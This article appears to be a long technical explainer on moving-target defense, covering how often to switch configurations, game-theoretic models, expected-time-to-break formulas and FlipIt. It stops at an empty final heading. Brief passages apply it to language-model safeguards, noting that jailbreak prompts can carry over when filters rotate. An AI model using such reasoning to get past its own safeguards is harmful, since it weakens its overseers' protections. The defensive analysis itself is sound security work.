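# How often to switch in moving-target defense: Markov game models and language-model safeguards

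## What moving-target defense is and what its models decide

Moving-target defense protects a computer system by repeatedly changing its configuration, so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. A configuration is one complete working setup, such as an operating system, a programming language plus a database, or an assignment of network addresses. The method was developed in network and web security. Its central question, how often to change, arises for any defense that outsiders can study over time, including the filters and refusal training that protect a deployed language model.

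A system that stays the same gives an attacker time. *Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense* (Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou, 2014) treats this as the attacker's main advantage, because intruders can scout for as long as they like, choose when to attack, and keep a back door open long after they get in. Administrators still have good reasons to leave a working system alone, since every change takes effort and may break something.

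Rotating operating systems takes away some of that time. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which several machines ran different operating systems and the defender redirected traffic from one machine to another at fixed intervals. An exploit written for Linux doesn't work on Windows, so an attacker must first find out which system is in use. Switching every 60 seconds often defeated attacks that relied on Nmap, a common network scanner. A scan could identify the operating system correctly within the minute, but a different system might be in use by the time the matching exploit arrived. Switching every 300 seconds seemed less effective against automated attack tools but still worked well against human experts.

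### Configurations, timing and movement

Sengupta and colleagues describe any moving-target defense by three components, ⟨C, T, M⟩. C is the set of available configurations, the timing function T determines when to switch, and the movement function M determines which configuration comes next.

C is often a product of smaller choices. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) gives the example of a mobile app that can use Python, Java or JavaScript and run on iOS or Android, which makes at most six configurations, and fewer if some pairs do not work together. The raw count can overstate the protection. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, rotated a small cloud service among four versions of Python and found that one version answered about a third of a millisecond more slowly than the others. An attacker in the same cloud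 region could recognise that version from response times alone, so only the other three still hid which version was running. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the longer a configuration stays up, the more measurements the attacker can take and the easier it is to recognise.

M takes the history of past configurations and returns the next one at random, because an attacker who watches long enough can learn any fixed rotation. In *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms*, Ballot (2022) reports that the most common choice in the literature is to pick uniformly, giving every configuration the same chance each time, but adds that this is not necessarily the best choice. It suits a defender who has no preference among configurations and knows nothing about likely attacks, but most defenders know something about them.

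Most early models fixed T and optimised M. The assumption of a fixed T was often unstated. If the defender and the attacker each move once per round, the interval is constant by construction, and the administrator must decide how long a round lasts in practice. Zhuang and colleagues named the "Timing Problem" and defined it as choosing when to adapt so that the defense becomes more effective at a reasonable cost, but they put off solving it until they had a theory of the attacker. Six years later, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) still held T constant.

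Some defenses switch on an event, such as a suspected intrusion. Others treat the time since the last switch as part of the situation and decide at every tick whether to stay or move, which multiplies the number of situations to plan for. Sengupta and colleagues also report a simple rule for setting a constant interval, which is to estimate from historical records how often attacks arrive and choose the longest interval that stays below the typical gap between them. The rule is easy to apply, but whether a switch comes soon enough depends on how long an attack takes to succeed, which the gap between attacks does not measure.

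### The price of moving and the price of waiting

With every switch, staff must test the new set-up, and the system may go down briefly or respond more slowly. Fast rotation may also need spare machines on standby. Sengupta and colleagues found that more than half of the implementations they reviewed existed only in simulation and about 13 percent had reached commercial use. They attribute the slow uptake to lost service quality and added expense.

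Waiting to switch also hurts the defender, who in the model of Li and colleagues loses a certain amount for every unit of time between a successful break-in and the next switch. Suppose an attack always takes 10 hours. If the defender switches every 24 hours, the attacker controls the system for 14 hours a day. Switching every 12 hours reduces this to 4 hours a day but doubles the switching cost. Switching every 9 hours keeps the attacker out entirely, and switching more often than that would add cost without adding protection. Real attack times vary, so the models give them a probability distribution, which makes the cut-off gradual instead of sharp.

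All of this assumes that a switch sends the attacker back to the beginning. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) gives the standard version of this assumption, that each reconfiguration "effectively resets the attacker's information". If the old exploit also works on the new configuration, the switch uses the defender's resources without setting the attacker back.

### Committing to odds that the attacker can see

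Because movement is random, the defender chooses probabilities, and a model must assume something about what the attacker knows of them. Models usually assume a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The defender is the leader because the system is in place before anyone attacks it.

In a simple example, a service can run in configuration A or B. At the start of each period, the defender picks one at random, choosing A with probability x. The attacker gets one attempt per period and has two tools, one that works only on A and one that works only on B. If the attacker breaks into A, the defender loses 12 and the attacker gains 2. If the attacker breaks into B, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 1. The attacker knows x from watching earlier periods but doesn't know which configuration is running now. The attacker's expected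 gain is therefore 2x from using the tool for A and 1 − x from using the tool for B. These are equal when x is one third.

| Probability of A | Attacker's best tool | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always A) | A | 12 |
| 1/2 | A | 6 |
| 1/3 | Tie | 2 or 4 |
| 0.33 | B | 2.01 |
| 0 (always B) | B | 3 |

Choosing between the two configurations by coin toss is worse for this defender than never moving. Alternating between them is worse still, with an average loss of 7.5, because the attacker can predict each turn. The defender gains by moving with the right probabilities, which depend on what each side stands to win or lose.

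When x is exactly one third, the attacker is indifferent between the two tools, and the defender loses 2 if the attacker picks the tool for B and 4 if the attacker picks the tool for A. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment, assuming the attacker responds optimally and breaks such ties in the defender's favour. The defender can do almost as well without relying on favourable tie-breaking, because setting x to 0.33 gives the attacker a strict reason to prefer the tool for B and raises the loss only to 2.01. The weak Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the attacker breaks ties against the defender. Under that assumption the example has no best commitment, because the loss keeps falling as x approaches one third from below, then jumps to 4 at one third. Sengupta and Kambhampati choose the strong version partly because it always exists and gives the defender a single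 well-defined value.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the odds the defender uses to choose each configuration. They argue that a stealthy and persistent attacker will eventually work out the strategy by probing the system, so the defender may as well plan as if it were public. They also assume that the attacker learns, at the start of each period, which configuration was running in the previous one, so only the current draw stays hidden. They present this as the worst case for the defender.

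The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the best-informed attacker, who may not be the most damaging one when the two sides value the same break-in differently. In the example, if the defender sets x to one third, an attacker who misjudges x and uses the tool for A causes an expected loss of 4. A well-informed attacker causes an expected loss of 2 when the tie goes in the defender's favor. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) still treats this equilibrium as the defender's optimal strategy, but argues that in repeated games it can take too long to find for a defender who must act promptly.

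### States, costs and three kinds of model

The example had no switching cost, and modelling one takes more than a single probability. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, report a criticism by Rass and colleagues that probabilities over configurations do not by themselves capture the cost of switching between configurations over time. To include that cost, a model must keep track of the system's previous configuration.

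A state is a description of the present that contains everything relevant to what happens next. In moving-target defense, it is usually the running configuration. The transition probability p_ij is the chance that the next state is j when the present one is i.

By setting transition probabilities, the defender can keep the system in each configuration for longer. In the example, a fresh draw each period with x at one third changes the configuration in 4 periods out of 9. If the defender instead moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.1, the system still spends a third of its time in A but switches in only 2 periods out of 15. However, an attacker who knows the previous configuration can now guess the current one fairly well, and the defender's expected loss from attacks rises from 2 to 5 per period. Switching less often therefore reduces the defender's total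 loss only if each switch costs more than about 9.6.

Comparing policies over a long future requires some way to add up costs, and the models use two:

- **Discounted cost** multiplies the cost of the k-th period from now by γ^k, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 10 that falls ten periods ahead counts as about 3.5 today.
- **Long-run average cost** divides total cost by total time, (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N), and lets N grow without limit. Here c_k is the cost of the k-th stay in a configuration and τ_k is its length.

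The choice between discounted and average cost affects how often the defender switches. The cost of a switch comes immediately and the benefit of avoiding a break-in comes later, so a low discount factor γ favours delaying the switch. The average weights all times equally, and it must be calculated as total cost divided by total time. For example, if a one-hour stay costs 6 and the four-hour stay after it costs 9, the average is 15 / 5 = 3 per hour. Averaging the two hourly rates, 6 and 2.25, would incorrectly give a little over 4.

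A Markov decision process models one decision-maker who acts repeatedly, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Its solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The defender's action is to choose the next configuration, or the probability of choosing each one, and decisions are one standard time step apart.

In a semi-Markov decision process, the time between decisions can vary, and the decision-maker may choose it. This makes it a natural model for deciding how often to switch. In the version Li and colleagues use, the defender chooses in each state the probability of each possible next configuration and the time until the next decision.

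A Markov game has two or more players with different aims. The next state and each player's reward depend on what all the players do. Each player's best policy therefore depends on the others' policies, and solving the game requires an equilibrium concept such as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Sengupta and colleagues argue that any moving-target defense fits this form, with configurations as the defender's actions and exploits as the attacker's. Sengupta and Kambhampati extend the model to a defender who knows only the probabilities of facing different types of attacker. One of their test cases is a web application with four configurations, which Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) had modelled in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense in Web Applications*.

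A game can sometimes be reduced to a decision process with a single decision-maker. Li and colleagues assume a myopic attacker, who picks the best attack for the present interval and does not plan beyond it. In their model the defender's strategy is fixed in advance and an attack does not change which configuration comes next, so an attacker gains nothing by looking further ahead. The defender can work out the attacker's reply to every possible choice, include it in the costs, and solve the problem alone. Other models instead drop the assumption that everyone sees the state. Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, use a partially observable game and show that the best strategies for both sides have a threshold form. Sengupta and colleagues warn in their survey that games of this kind become hard to solve at the size of real systems.

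In *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense*, Zhu and Başar (2013) weighed the cost of each reconfiguration against the reduction in risk and derived explicit formulas for the best randomisation. Pawlick and colleagues describe the model as a series of zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In each round, the defender arranges systems with different vulnerabilities, the attacker picks a path through them, and the defender updates the arrangement after learning more about the risk. The defender still optimises each round separately. Pawlick and colleagues see the work as pointing towards a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, in which the defender would minimise total risk over all rounds and might accept a costly switch now to benefit later rounds.

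## Checking whether a switch sets the attacker back

A switch protects the system only if it sets the attacker back. The size of the setback depends on the kind of attack, and for some common kinds it is close to zero, however often the defender switches.

### Guessing a secret that keeps changing

Blind guessing is the simplest case. Suppose a defense hides one secret among N equally likely values, such as a server's address or the location of some code in memory, and a wrong guess rules out only that value. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker never has to repeat a failed value and needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average. If the defender redraws the secret after every try, earlier failures no longer help the attacker, so each try succeeds with probability 1/N and the average rises to N. Redrawing more often than once per try adds nothing. Switching therefore multiplies the average number of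 tries by at most 2N/(N + 1), which is just under two when N is large.

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight argue in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* that re-randomising a program's memory layout or instruction set gains the defender no more than one extra bit of randomness. In one of their examples, Shacham and colleagues attacked an Apache web server whose memory layout had only 16 bits of randomness, and the attack took 216 seconds on average. Redrawing the layout after every guess would have increased that to about seven minutes, as would a fixed layout with 17 bits.

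The same arithmetic applies to network addresses. In *FRVM*, Sharma, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each server several short-lived virtual addresses and changing them at random. A scan of all N addresses is certain to find a host whose address is fixed. If the address changes at random after every probe, N probes find the host with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, about 63 percent for large N.

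The benefit almost vanishes for shorter scans. A scan covering 10 percent of the addresses would find a host with a fixed address 10 percent of the time. Sharma and colleagues calculate that the same scan succeeds 9.5 percent of the time against shuffled addresses, and they conclude that shuffling protects at least 90.5 percent of hosts. They also report that shuffling reduces the attacker's success fivefold in a network of five servers. Their formulas count all five servers as targets in the static network but only one in the shuffled network, which seems to explain the whole difference.

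*Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (2014) uses probability models, simulations and real traffic records to find where shuffling works. It concludes that shuffling is acceptable when a large address space contains only a few vulnerable systems, and that it burdens legitimate users. In a network like that, a short scan has little chance of success even without shuffling.

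### The expected time to a first break

Unlike blind guessing, many attacks build on earlier steps. A single formula covers both kinds. Let the attack time T be the time an attacker needs to break the current configuration from a fresh start, and let the defender switch every τ hours. Assume that each switch sends the attacker back to the beginning, with a new and independent value of T. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, model attacks this way, with a separate distribution of attack times for each configuration.

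Every interval is then a separate attempt. It succeeds with probability P(T ≤ τ). It lasts T hours if the attack succeeds and τ hours if it doesn't, so its average length is E[min(T, τ)]. The attacker needs 1 / P(T ≤ τ) attempts on average, and multiplying the two gives

**Expected time to first break = E[min(T, τ)] / P(T ≤ τ).**

For blind guessing with m tries between redraws, the formula gives N − (m − 1)/2 tries. This equals N when the defender redraws after every try and (N + 1)/2 when a full search fits between redraws. If the defender redraws twice per full search, it is roughly three quarters of N.

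Now suppose T has an exponential distribution with mean μ. This distribution is memoryless: however long the attacker has already worked, the expected remaining time is still μ. Someone who sends phishing emails and waits for an employee to open one is roughly in this position, since a week of failures brings success no closer. For the exponential distribution,

- P(T ≤ τ) = 1 − e^(−τ/μ)
- E[min(T, τ)] = μ(1 − e^(−τ/μ))

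The bracket cancels, so the expected time to a first break is μ for any τ. Even switching every minute doesn't delay the first break on average. Switching can still evict an attacker who has already broken in, and the choice of a cost-minimising interval has to account for that benefit.

An attack may instead have three successive stages, such as identifying the software, finding a flaw in it and building a working exploit. If each stage takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 8 hours, the whole attack averages 24 hours. A 24-hour switching interval is long enough for all three stages 58 percent of the time, an 8-hour interval 8 percent of the time, and a 2-hour interval about 0.2 percent of the time. The table gives the expected hours to a first break.

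| Average time between switches | One memoryless stage | Three stages, switches at fixed intervals | Three stages, switches at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 32 | 33 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 97 | 56 |
| 2 hours | 24 | 925 | 248 |

Both attacks take 24 hours on average against a system that never changes. Switching delays only the attack that accumulates progress, because each switch destroys that progress. If that attack has three stages and the switching interval τ is very short, the expected time to the first break grows roughly as 1/τ², so halving τ roughly quadruples it. To choose a schedule, the defender therefore needs to know how the attacker's chance of success changes during an attempt, as well as the average attack time.

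The last column comes from a Markov chain whose state is the number of stages the attacker has completed. The attacker completes stages at a rate r, here one per 8 hours, and switches occur at random at a rate λ. The chance of completing three stages before the next switch is q = (r / (r + λ))³, and the expected time to a first break is (1/q − 1)/λ. With daily switching, random timing does about as well as a fixed clock. With 8-hour and 2-hour intervals it does much worse, because some configurations stay up much longer than average, which gives the attacker time to finish. The attacker in this model gains nothing from predicting a switch, so the table leaves out the advantage random timing has where prediction does help.

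Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016) use Markov chains more generally in *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games*. They calculate an attacker's probability of success from a chain that follows the attacker's progress and the defender's moves, and relate it to the time or money the attacker spends. They summarise a defense's strength in a measure called security capacity, and apply their method to defenses such as changing network addresses and hiding one or several targets. Li and Zheng point out that earlier Markov models predict how long a system will survive under simple defenses but don't identify the best strategy.

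Switching can also make the first break happen sooner. Suppose a defender has two configurations, one that is always broken after 1 hour of attack and one that is always broken after 99 hours, and doesn't know which is which. Choosing one at random and keeping it gives an average of 50 hours. If the defender instead chooses again at random every hour, the attacker has an even chance of facing the weak configuration each hour, and the average drops to 2 hours. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, also found settings that reduce security. They used closed-form equations and a Petri net, a diagram-based model of how events trigger one another, and the two methods agreed.

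### When some progress survives

The 925-hour figure depends on a full reset, in which the attacker must start again after every switch. In a partial reset, the attacker keeps some knowledge or a working attack. An attacker who has learned how a web application behaves still knows this after the database changes, and a prompt that gets past one set of language-model filters may also get past the next.

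Switching can lose most of its delaying effect if even a little of the attacker's progress survives each switch. In the earlier three-stage attack, with a switch every 2 hours, the expected time to a first break falls from 925 hours to about 83 if the attacker keeps the results of a completed first stage. If the results of the first two stages both survive, it falls to 24 hours, the same as with no switching, because the one stage that a switch can still interrupt is memoryless.

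What survives depends on how the attack works. Evans and colleagues compare five kinds of attack on randomised programs:

| Attack | How it works | Effect of repeated re-randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses something the randomisation leaves unchanged | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the randomisation to the attacker's input | None |
| Brute force or entropy reduction | Tries values, or covers many values with one attempt | At most doubles the expected time |
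| Probing | Extracts information with one request and uses it in the next | Can help if changes are very fast |
| Incremental | Finds a secret piece by piece over many probes | Can help substantially |

A database injection attack on a web server is an example of circumvention. It exploits the application's logic, so shuffling the server's memory makes no difference at any speed.

Incremental attacks resemble the three-stage example. Evans and colleagues consider a four-byte key that the attacker finds one byte at a time, with 256 possible values for each byte and a clear signal when a guess is right. Against a fixed key, the attack needs 514 probes on average and never more than 1,024. If the key changes every 100 probes, the first-break formula gives an average of about 110,000 probes. The average rises to about 8.5 million if the key changes every 25 probes, and to about 17 billion if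 it changes every 4, the fewest probes in which the attack can succeed.

Evans and colleagues call a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 percent. How soon depends on the probing rate. With a change every 100 probes, the attacker reaches 90 percent after about 250,000 probes, which takes around four minutes at a thousand probes a second and almost three days at one a second. Limiting the request rate would therefore make the same switching schedule much more useful.

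Keys can be changed after a few network messages without a large slowdown. Evans and colleagues found that changing the keys of a randomised instruction set every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14 percent on average. They also suggest changing keys after suspicious events such as a crash, which often follows a wrong guess. Because an attacker may find a probe that doesn't trigger such an event, Evans and colleagues favour changing keys on a timer as well.

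Another suggestion is to combine defenses so that the attacker can't work on them separately. For example, if an attacker must guess a 24-bit memory address and one byte of an instruction key in the same attempt, and a failure doesn't reveal which guess was wrong, the attacker must search 32 bits. The defender can then stagger the changes so that the whole combination never stays the same for long. If the attacker can test each part alone, the numbers of possible guesses add instead of multiplying, and most of the benefit is lost.

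### Moving between platforms

An experiment with real exploits shows that the same switching can help against one attacker and hurt against another. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014) ran an application on a pool of up to five operating systems and switched it to a different one at random every 40 to 60 seconds. They used one exploit that worked only on Gentoo and another that worked on Fedora and CentOS. Neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. In each 15-minute trial, one or both exploits arrived at random times and hit every platform in the pool at once, including the idle ones. The researchers ran 300 trials for each set-up and measured how much of the time an attacker who needed uninterrupted control for some period would succeed.

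Adding platforms raised the attacker's success when the attacker needed between 60 and 120 seconds of control, and lowered it when the attacker needed more than 120 seconds. Okhravi and colleagues found the results so unexpected that they first suspected an error in their data.

Their explanation starts with how many vulnerable platforms the attacker needs in a row. If three of the five platforms are vulnerable, the first is vulnerable with probability 3/5. Each move takes the application to a different platform, so after a vulnerable platform the next is vulnerable with probability 2/4. The chance of two vulnerable platforms in a row is 30 percent, of three 15 percent, and of four 7.5 percent. An attacker with a long task therefore often loses control partway through. An attacker with a short task needs fewer in a row, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a vulnerable platform.

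Okhravi and colleagues note that an attacker who needs only one long enough run of vulnerable platforms will eventually get it, just as someone who keeps tossing a coin will eventually see ten heads in a row. With their probabilities and an average stay of 50 seconds, the attacker needs about 4 minutes on average to get a run of two vulnerable platforms and about 21 minutes to get a run of four. If one such run is enough to cause permanent damage, a system that must operate for months needs more than this kind of rotation.

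Most of the attacker's success in these trials came from an incomplete reset. An exploit that reached an idle platform stayed there, and the application later moved onto a machine the attacker already controlled. Okhravi and colleagues then restored each idle platform to a clean state before using it again. Even when they relaunched the exploits every 20 seconds on average, the attacker never held control for more than 60 seconds, the longest possible stay on one platform. Cleaning removed the attacker's access but didn't stop the exploit from working again, so an attacker who needed less than a minute of control could still succeed.

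Cleaning isn't always practical. A companion study, *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (Carter, Okhravi and Riordan, 2014), assumed that the defender couldn't restore a compromised platform, because reinstalling an operating system takes a long time and doing it continually requires many spare machines. Under that assumption, changing platforms helped against persistent disruption of a service but made fast, single compromises easier.

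Carter and colleagues also show that a smaller pool of platforms can be safer. Suppose three of five platforms are vulnerable and the attacker needs control for more than half the total time. If the defender rotates evenly through all five, the attacker has control 60 percent of the time and wins. If the defender instead picks two platforms at random at the start, without knowing which are vulnerable, and alternates between them, the attacker wins only if both are vulnerable. The chance of that is 30 percent.

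### Changing code before a leak is useful

For some attacks, the defender can make a change before the attacker can use leaked information. Code-reuse attacks are the best-studied example. The attacker can't insert new code, so they string together fragments of code already in the program, and must know where those fragments are in memory. Most operating systems randomise these locations when a program starts, but a server program may run for months, and a leaked address stays valid throughout.

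*Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues, 2015) describes TASR, a system that times each change to when a leak could occur. An attacker learns about the program's memory from its output and attacks through its input. TASR therefore moves the code after the program produces output and before it processes the next input, so any leaked code address is out of date by the time the attacker can use it. On a standard set of benchmark programs, this slowed execution by 2.1 percent on average and 10.1 percent at most.

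A timer has to be fast to match that. Giuffrida and colleagues had earlier built a system that could re-randomise memory once a second, but Bigelow and colleagues argue that a remote attacker can extract an address and send the attack within one second, even if this takes several exchanges over the network. Some timed changes are also wasted because they happen when nobody could be attacking. But TASR does not stop attacks that alter only data or that rely on the distance between two locations instead of their absolute addresses.

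*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) still uses a timer, but a much faster one, moving a program's code every 20 to 50 milliseconds. Attackers are often tens of milliseconds away from a server over the network, so a leaked location can expire before a reply arrives. At 50-millisecond intervals, Shuffler slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 14.9 percent. That is several times TASR's average slowdown, but unlike TASR, Shuffler doesn't need the program's source code.

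How fast a timer must be depends on how much the attacker has to collect. In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on programs whose code is rearranged in such detail that one leaked address reveals only a small part of the layout. The attacker must search memory for usable code fragments while the program runs. The researchers measured the shortest time an attacker would need to gather a useful set, and found that changing the layout at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the application, would prevent this. In the first-break formula, P(T ≤ τ) is zero when the interval τ is shorter than the fastest possible attack, so the attack would never succeed.

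This is consistent with the argument that one second is too slow. The simpler randomisation in ordinary use moves a whole block of code together, so one leaked address reveals the location of everything in the block. The attacker can then skip the search, and the attack takes little longer than the network exchange. Ahmed and colleagues also limit their result to attacks that search for code fragments in this way. A defender who used a 1.5-second timer against an attacker with a faster way to get the same information would incur the overhead of every change and gain little from it.

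## Setting a single switching interval from attack time and switching cost

When every attack needs some minimum time, the defender can switch just before that time is up. Many attacks have no useful minimum, because a lucky guess or a careless employee can let the attacker in within minutes. The defender must then accept some break-ins, and the right interval depends on how the harm they cause compares with the switching cost.

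Take a defender with a single timer. Every τ hours the defender pays a switching cost m, and the switch evicts any attacker, who must start again. An attack takes a random time T. From the moment it succeeds until the next switch, the defender loses L per hour. The attacker therefore has control for max(τ − T, 0) hours in each interval, and the defender's average cost per hour is

**C(τ) = [m + L · E(max(τ − T, 0))] / τ.**

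Li and Zheng's model reduces to this formula, with L equal to 1, when the system has only one configuration. They assume that a switch takes no time, that the attacker notices it at once and starts again, and that the defender knows the distribution of T but not how long any particular attack will take. They also allow a switching cost for restoring the system to its current configuration, so m can be the cost of a clean reinstall. The best interval below is derived from these assumptions and has not been tested experimentally.

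### The best interval against a memoryless attack

Suppose T is exponential with rate λ, so that the mean attack time is 1/λ. Let x = λτ, which is the interval measured in mean attack times. The attacker's expected time in control is then τ − (1 − e^(−x))/λ, and the average cost becomes

C = L − [L(1 − e^(−x)) − λm] / x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best interval:

**m = (L/λ) · [1 − e^(−x)(1 + x)].**

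The expression in square brackets rises steadily from 0 towards 1 as x grows, so there is exactly one best interval if m is less than L/λ, and no finite one otherwise. Substituting the condition into the cost gives a minimum of L(1 − e^(−x)) per hour.

The minimum average cost per hour is L times the probability that the attacker is in control when the interval ends. This product is also the hourly cost of waiting a little longer. While it is below the average cost, waiting lowers the average, so the defender should switch when the two are equal.

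The limit L/λ is the most a switch can save. An evicted attacker takes 1/λ hours on average to get back in, so a switch keeps the attacker out for at most that long on average, saving L per hour. If m is L/λ or more, every schedule costs more than L per hour, and the defender does better to leave the attacker in place.

When m is small, the expression in brackets is close to x²/2, which gives the square-root rule **τ ≈ √(2m/(Lλ))**. The interval doubles if the switching cost quadruples, and halves if attacks become four times as fast.

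Suppose a compromise costs 100 per hour and the mean attack time is 10 hours, so L/λ is 1,000.

| Switching cost m | Best interval (hours) | Square-root rule (hours) | Minimum cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 200 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 56 |
| 500 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 81 |
| 900 | 38.9 | 13.4 | 98 |
| 1,000 or more | Never switch | – | 100 |

The square-root rule always gives too short an interval, but the error hardly matters when the switching cost is low. At m = 50, it raises the cost from 29.9 to 30.1 per hour. At m = 900, it leads to a cost of 112 per hour, which is worse than never switching.

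Switching reduces the defender's losses from a memoryless attack by ending each compromise. It does not delay the first break, which comes after 10 hours on average whatever the interval. Without switching, the attacker gets in once and stays, so the long-run cost is the full 100 per hour. With a switch every 3.6 hours, the attacker has control about 16 percent of the time. The defender then spends about 14 per hour on switches and loses about 16 per hour to attacks.

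The argument fails if most of the damage happens at the moment of the break, as when an intruder copies a customer database, because evicting the intruder afterwards doesn't recover the data. Switching neither delays nor reduces the harm from a memoryless attack that does all its damage at once, so the defender should spend the money elsewhere.

### When attack times are more predictable

The same reasoning applies to other distributions of T. Switching can be worthwhile only if m is less than L times the mean attack time. For any smooth distribution, the cost at the best interval is again L times the chance that an attack succeeds within that interval.

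The best interval also depends on how attack times vary around the mean. These examples keep L at 100, m at 50 and the mean attack time at 10 hours. If the attack has three equal memoryless stages and each switch wipes out all progress, the best interval is 4.6 hours and the cost falls from 30 to 16 per hour. If every attack takes exactly 10 hours, switching every 10 hours prevents all losses to attacks and costs 5 per hour.

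Assuming the wrong distribution of attack times raises the defender's cost. Switching every 3.6 hours costs 14 per hour instead of 5 if attacks always take 10 hours, and switching every 10 hours costs 42 per hour instead of 30 if attack times are memoryless.

Tests on networks sometimes show the sharp threshold that fairly regular attack times would produce. *MTD-Playground* (2026) compared intervals of 10, 20 and 30 seconds in several attack scenarios. At 10 seconds, between 4 and 20 percent of attacks succeeded. At 20 and 30 seconds, attackers had time to use their scan results, and the defender's advantage disappeared. *MTD-Playground* recommends keeping the interval shorter than the total time an attacker needs for reconnaissance and exploitation. That advice suits attacks that take a fairly regular time, but memoryless attacks have no such threshold, so the defender has to weigh costs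 instead.

### FlipIt: an attacker who also pays to move

So far the attacker has attacked without pause and at no cost. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) gives the attacker a budget too. Three of its four authors worked at the research laboratory of RSA, a security company that had suffered a long, stealthy intrusion of the kind the paper models.

In FlipIt, a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a server or a cryptographic key. Either can move at any time and take control immediately. For example, the defender might reset a password and the attacker might steal the new one. Each move costs the defender k₀ and the attacker k₁, measured in time, so a move that costs 2 hours cancels the value of two hours of control. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. A move by a player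 who already has control is wasted. Each player's payoff, which van Dijk and colleagues call the benefit, is the long-run fraction of time in control minus the average cost of moves per hour.

The simplest strategy is periodic: a player moves at fixed intervals, starting at a random time. Suppose the defender makes α₀ moves per hour and the attacker makes α₁, which is no more than α₀. The attacker moves in a given defender interval with probability α₁/α₀. That move falls at a random point, so on average it gives the attacker half the interval. The payoffs are:

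- Defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀
- Attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁

If the attacker moves more often, the defender is in control for a fraction α₀/(2α₁) of the time and the attacker for the rest. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own rate. The equilibrium rates depend on which player has the lower cost per move.

| Move costs | Defender's rate | Attacker's rate | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
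|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₀ < k₁ | 1/(2k₁) | k₀/(2k₁²) | 1 − k₀/k₁ | 0 |
| k₀ = k₁ | 1/(2k₀) | 1/(2k₀) | 0 | 0 |
| k₀ > k₁ | k₁/(2k₀²) | 1/(2k₀) | 0 | 1 − k₁/k₀ |

For example, suppose each move costs the defender the equivalent of 1 hour of control and the attacker 4 hours. The defender then moves every 8 hours and the attacker every 32 hours. The attacker has control an eighth of the time, but its moves cost the same amount, so its payoff is zero. The defender has control the other seven eighths of the time, and subtracting an eighth for the cost of its moves leaves a payoff of three quarters.

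### Driving the attacker out

The defender in this example can do better by moving slightly more often and letting the attacker know. The attacker's payoff is α₁ × (1/(2α₀) − k₁), which is negative at any positive rate α₁ once α₀ exceeds 1/(2k₁). With an interval just under 8 hours, α₀ is above that threshold, so the attacker does better by not attacking. The defender then keeps control all the time, and its payoff rises to nearly seven eighths after subtracting about an eighth for moves.

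In this Stackelberg version of the game, Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender's best commitment is to drive the attacker out when k₁ is at least about 0.54 times k₀. If k₁ is lower than that, the defender does better to move slowly and tolerate an attacker who has control most of the time.

Deterrence can also work in the earlier example, where attacks take 10 hours on average. At m = 50 and the best interval of 3.6 hours, the attacker has control for about 0.56 hours per interval. A rational attacker stops if each new attempt costs more than 0.56 hours of control are worth.

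The defender can then choose an interval short enough to deter attacks. If an attempt costs the attacker as much as one hour of control is worth, any interval shorter than about 4.8 hours makes attacks unprofitable. Switching about that often costs the defender about 10 per hour, with no added cost from attacks. If an attempt costs the attacker only a quarter of an hour of control, the defender must switch every 2.3 hours, which costs about 22 per hour, still less than the 30 per hour cost of tolerating a persistent attacker. In this example, deterrence costs the defender less than tolerating attacks as long as an attempt costs the attacker more than about 0.13 hours of control.

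Some attackers ignore costs or value control more than the defender expects. The defender loses little by trying to deter them, because the average cost changes slowly near its minimum. Even if the attacks continue, the 4.8-hour and 2.3-hour schedules cost about 31 and 32 per hour, compared with 30 at the best interval.

### Attackers who learn the timing

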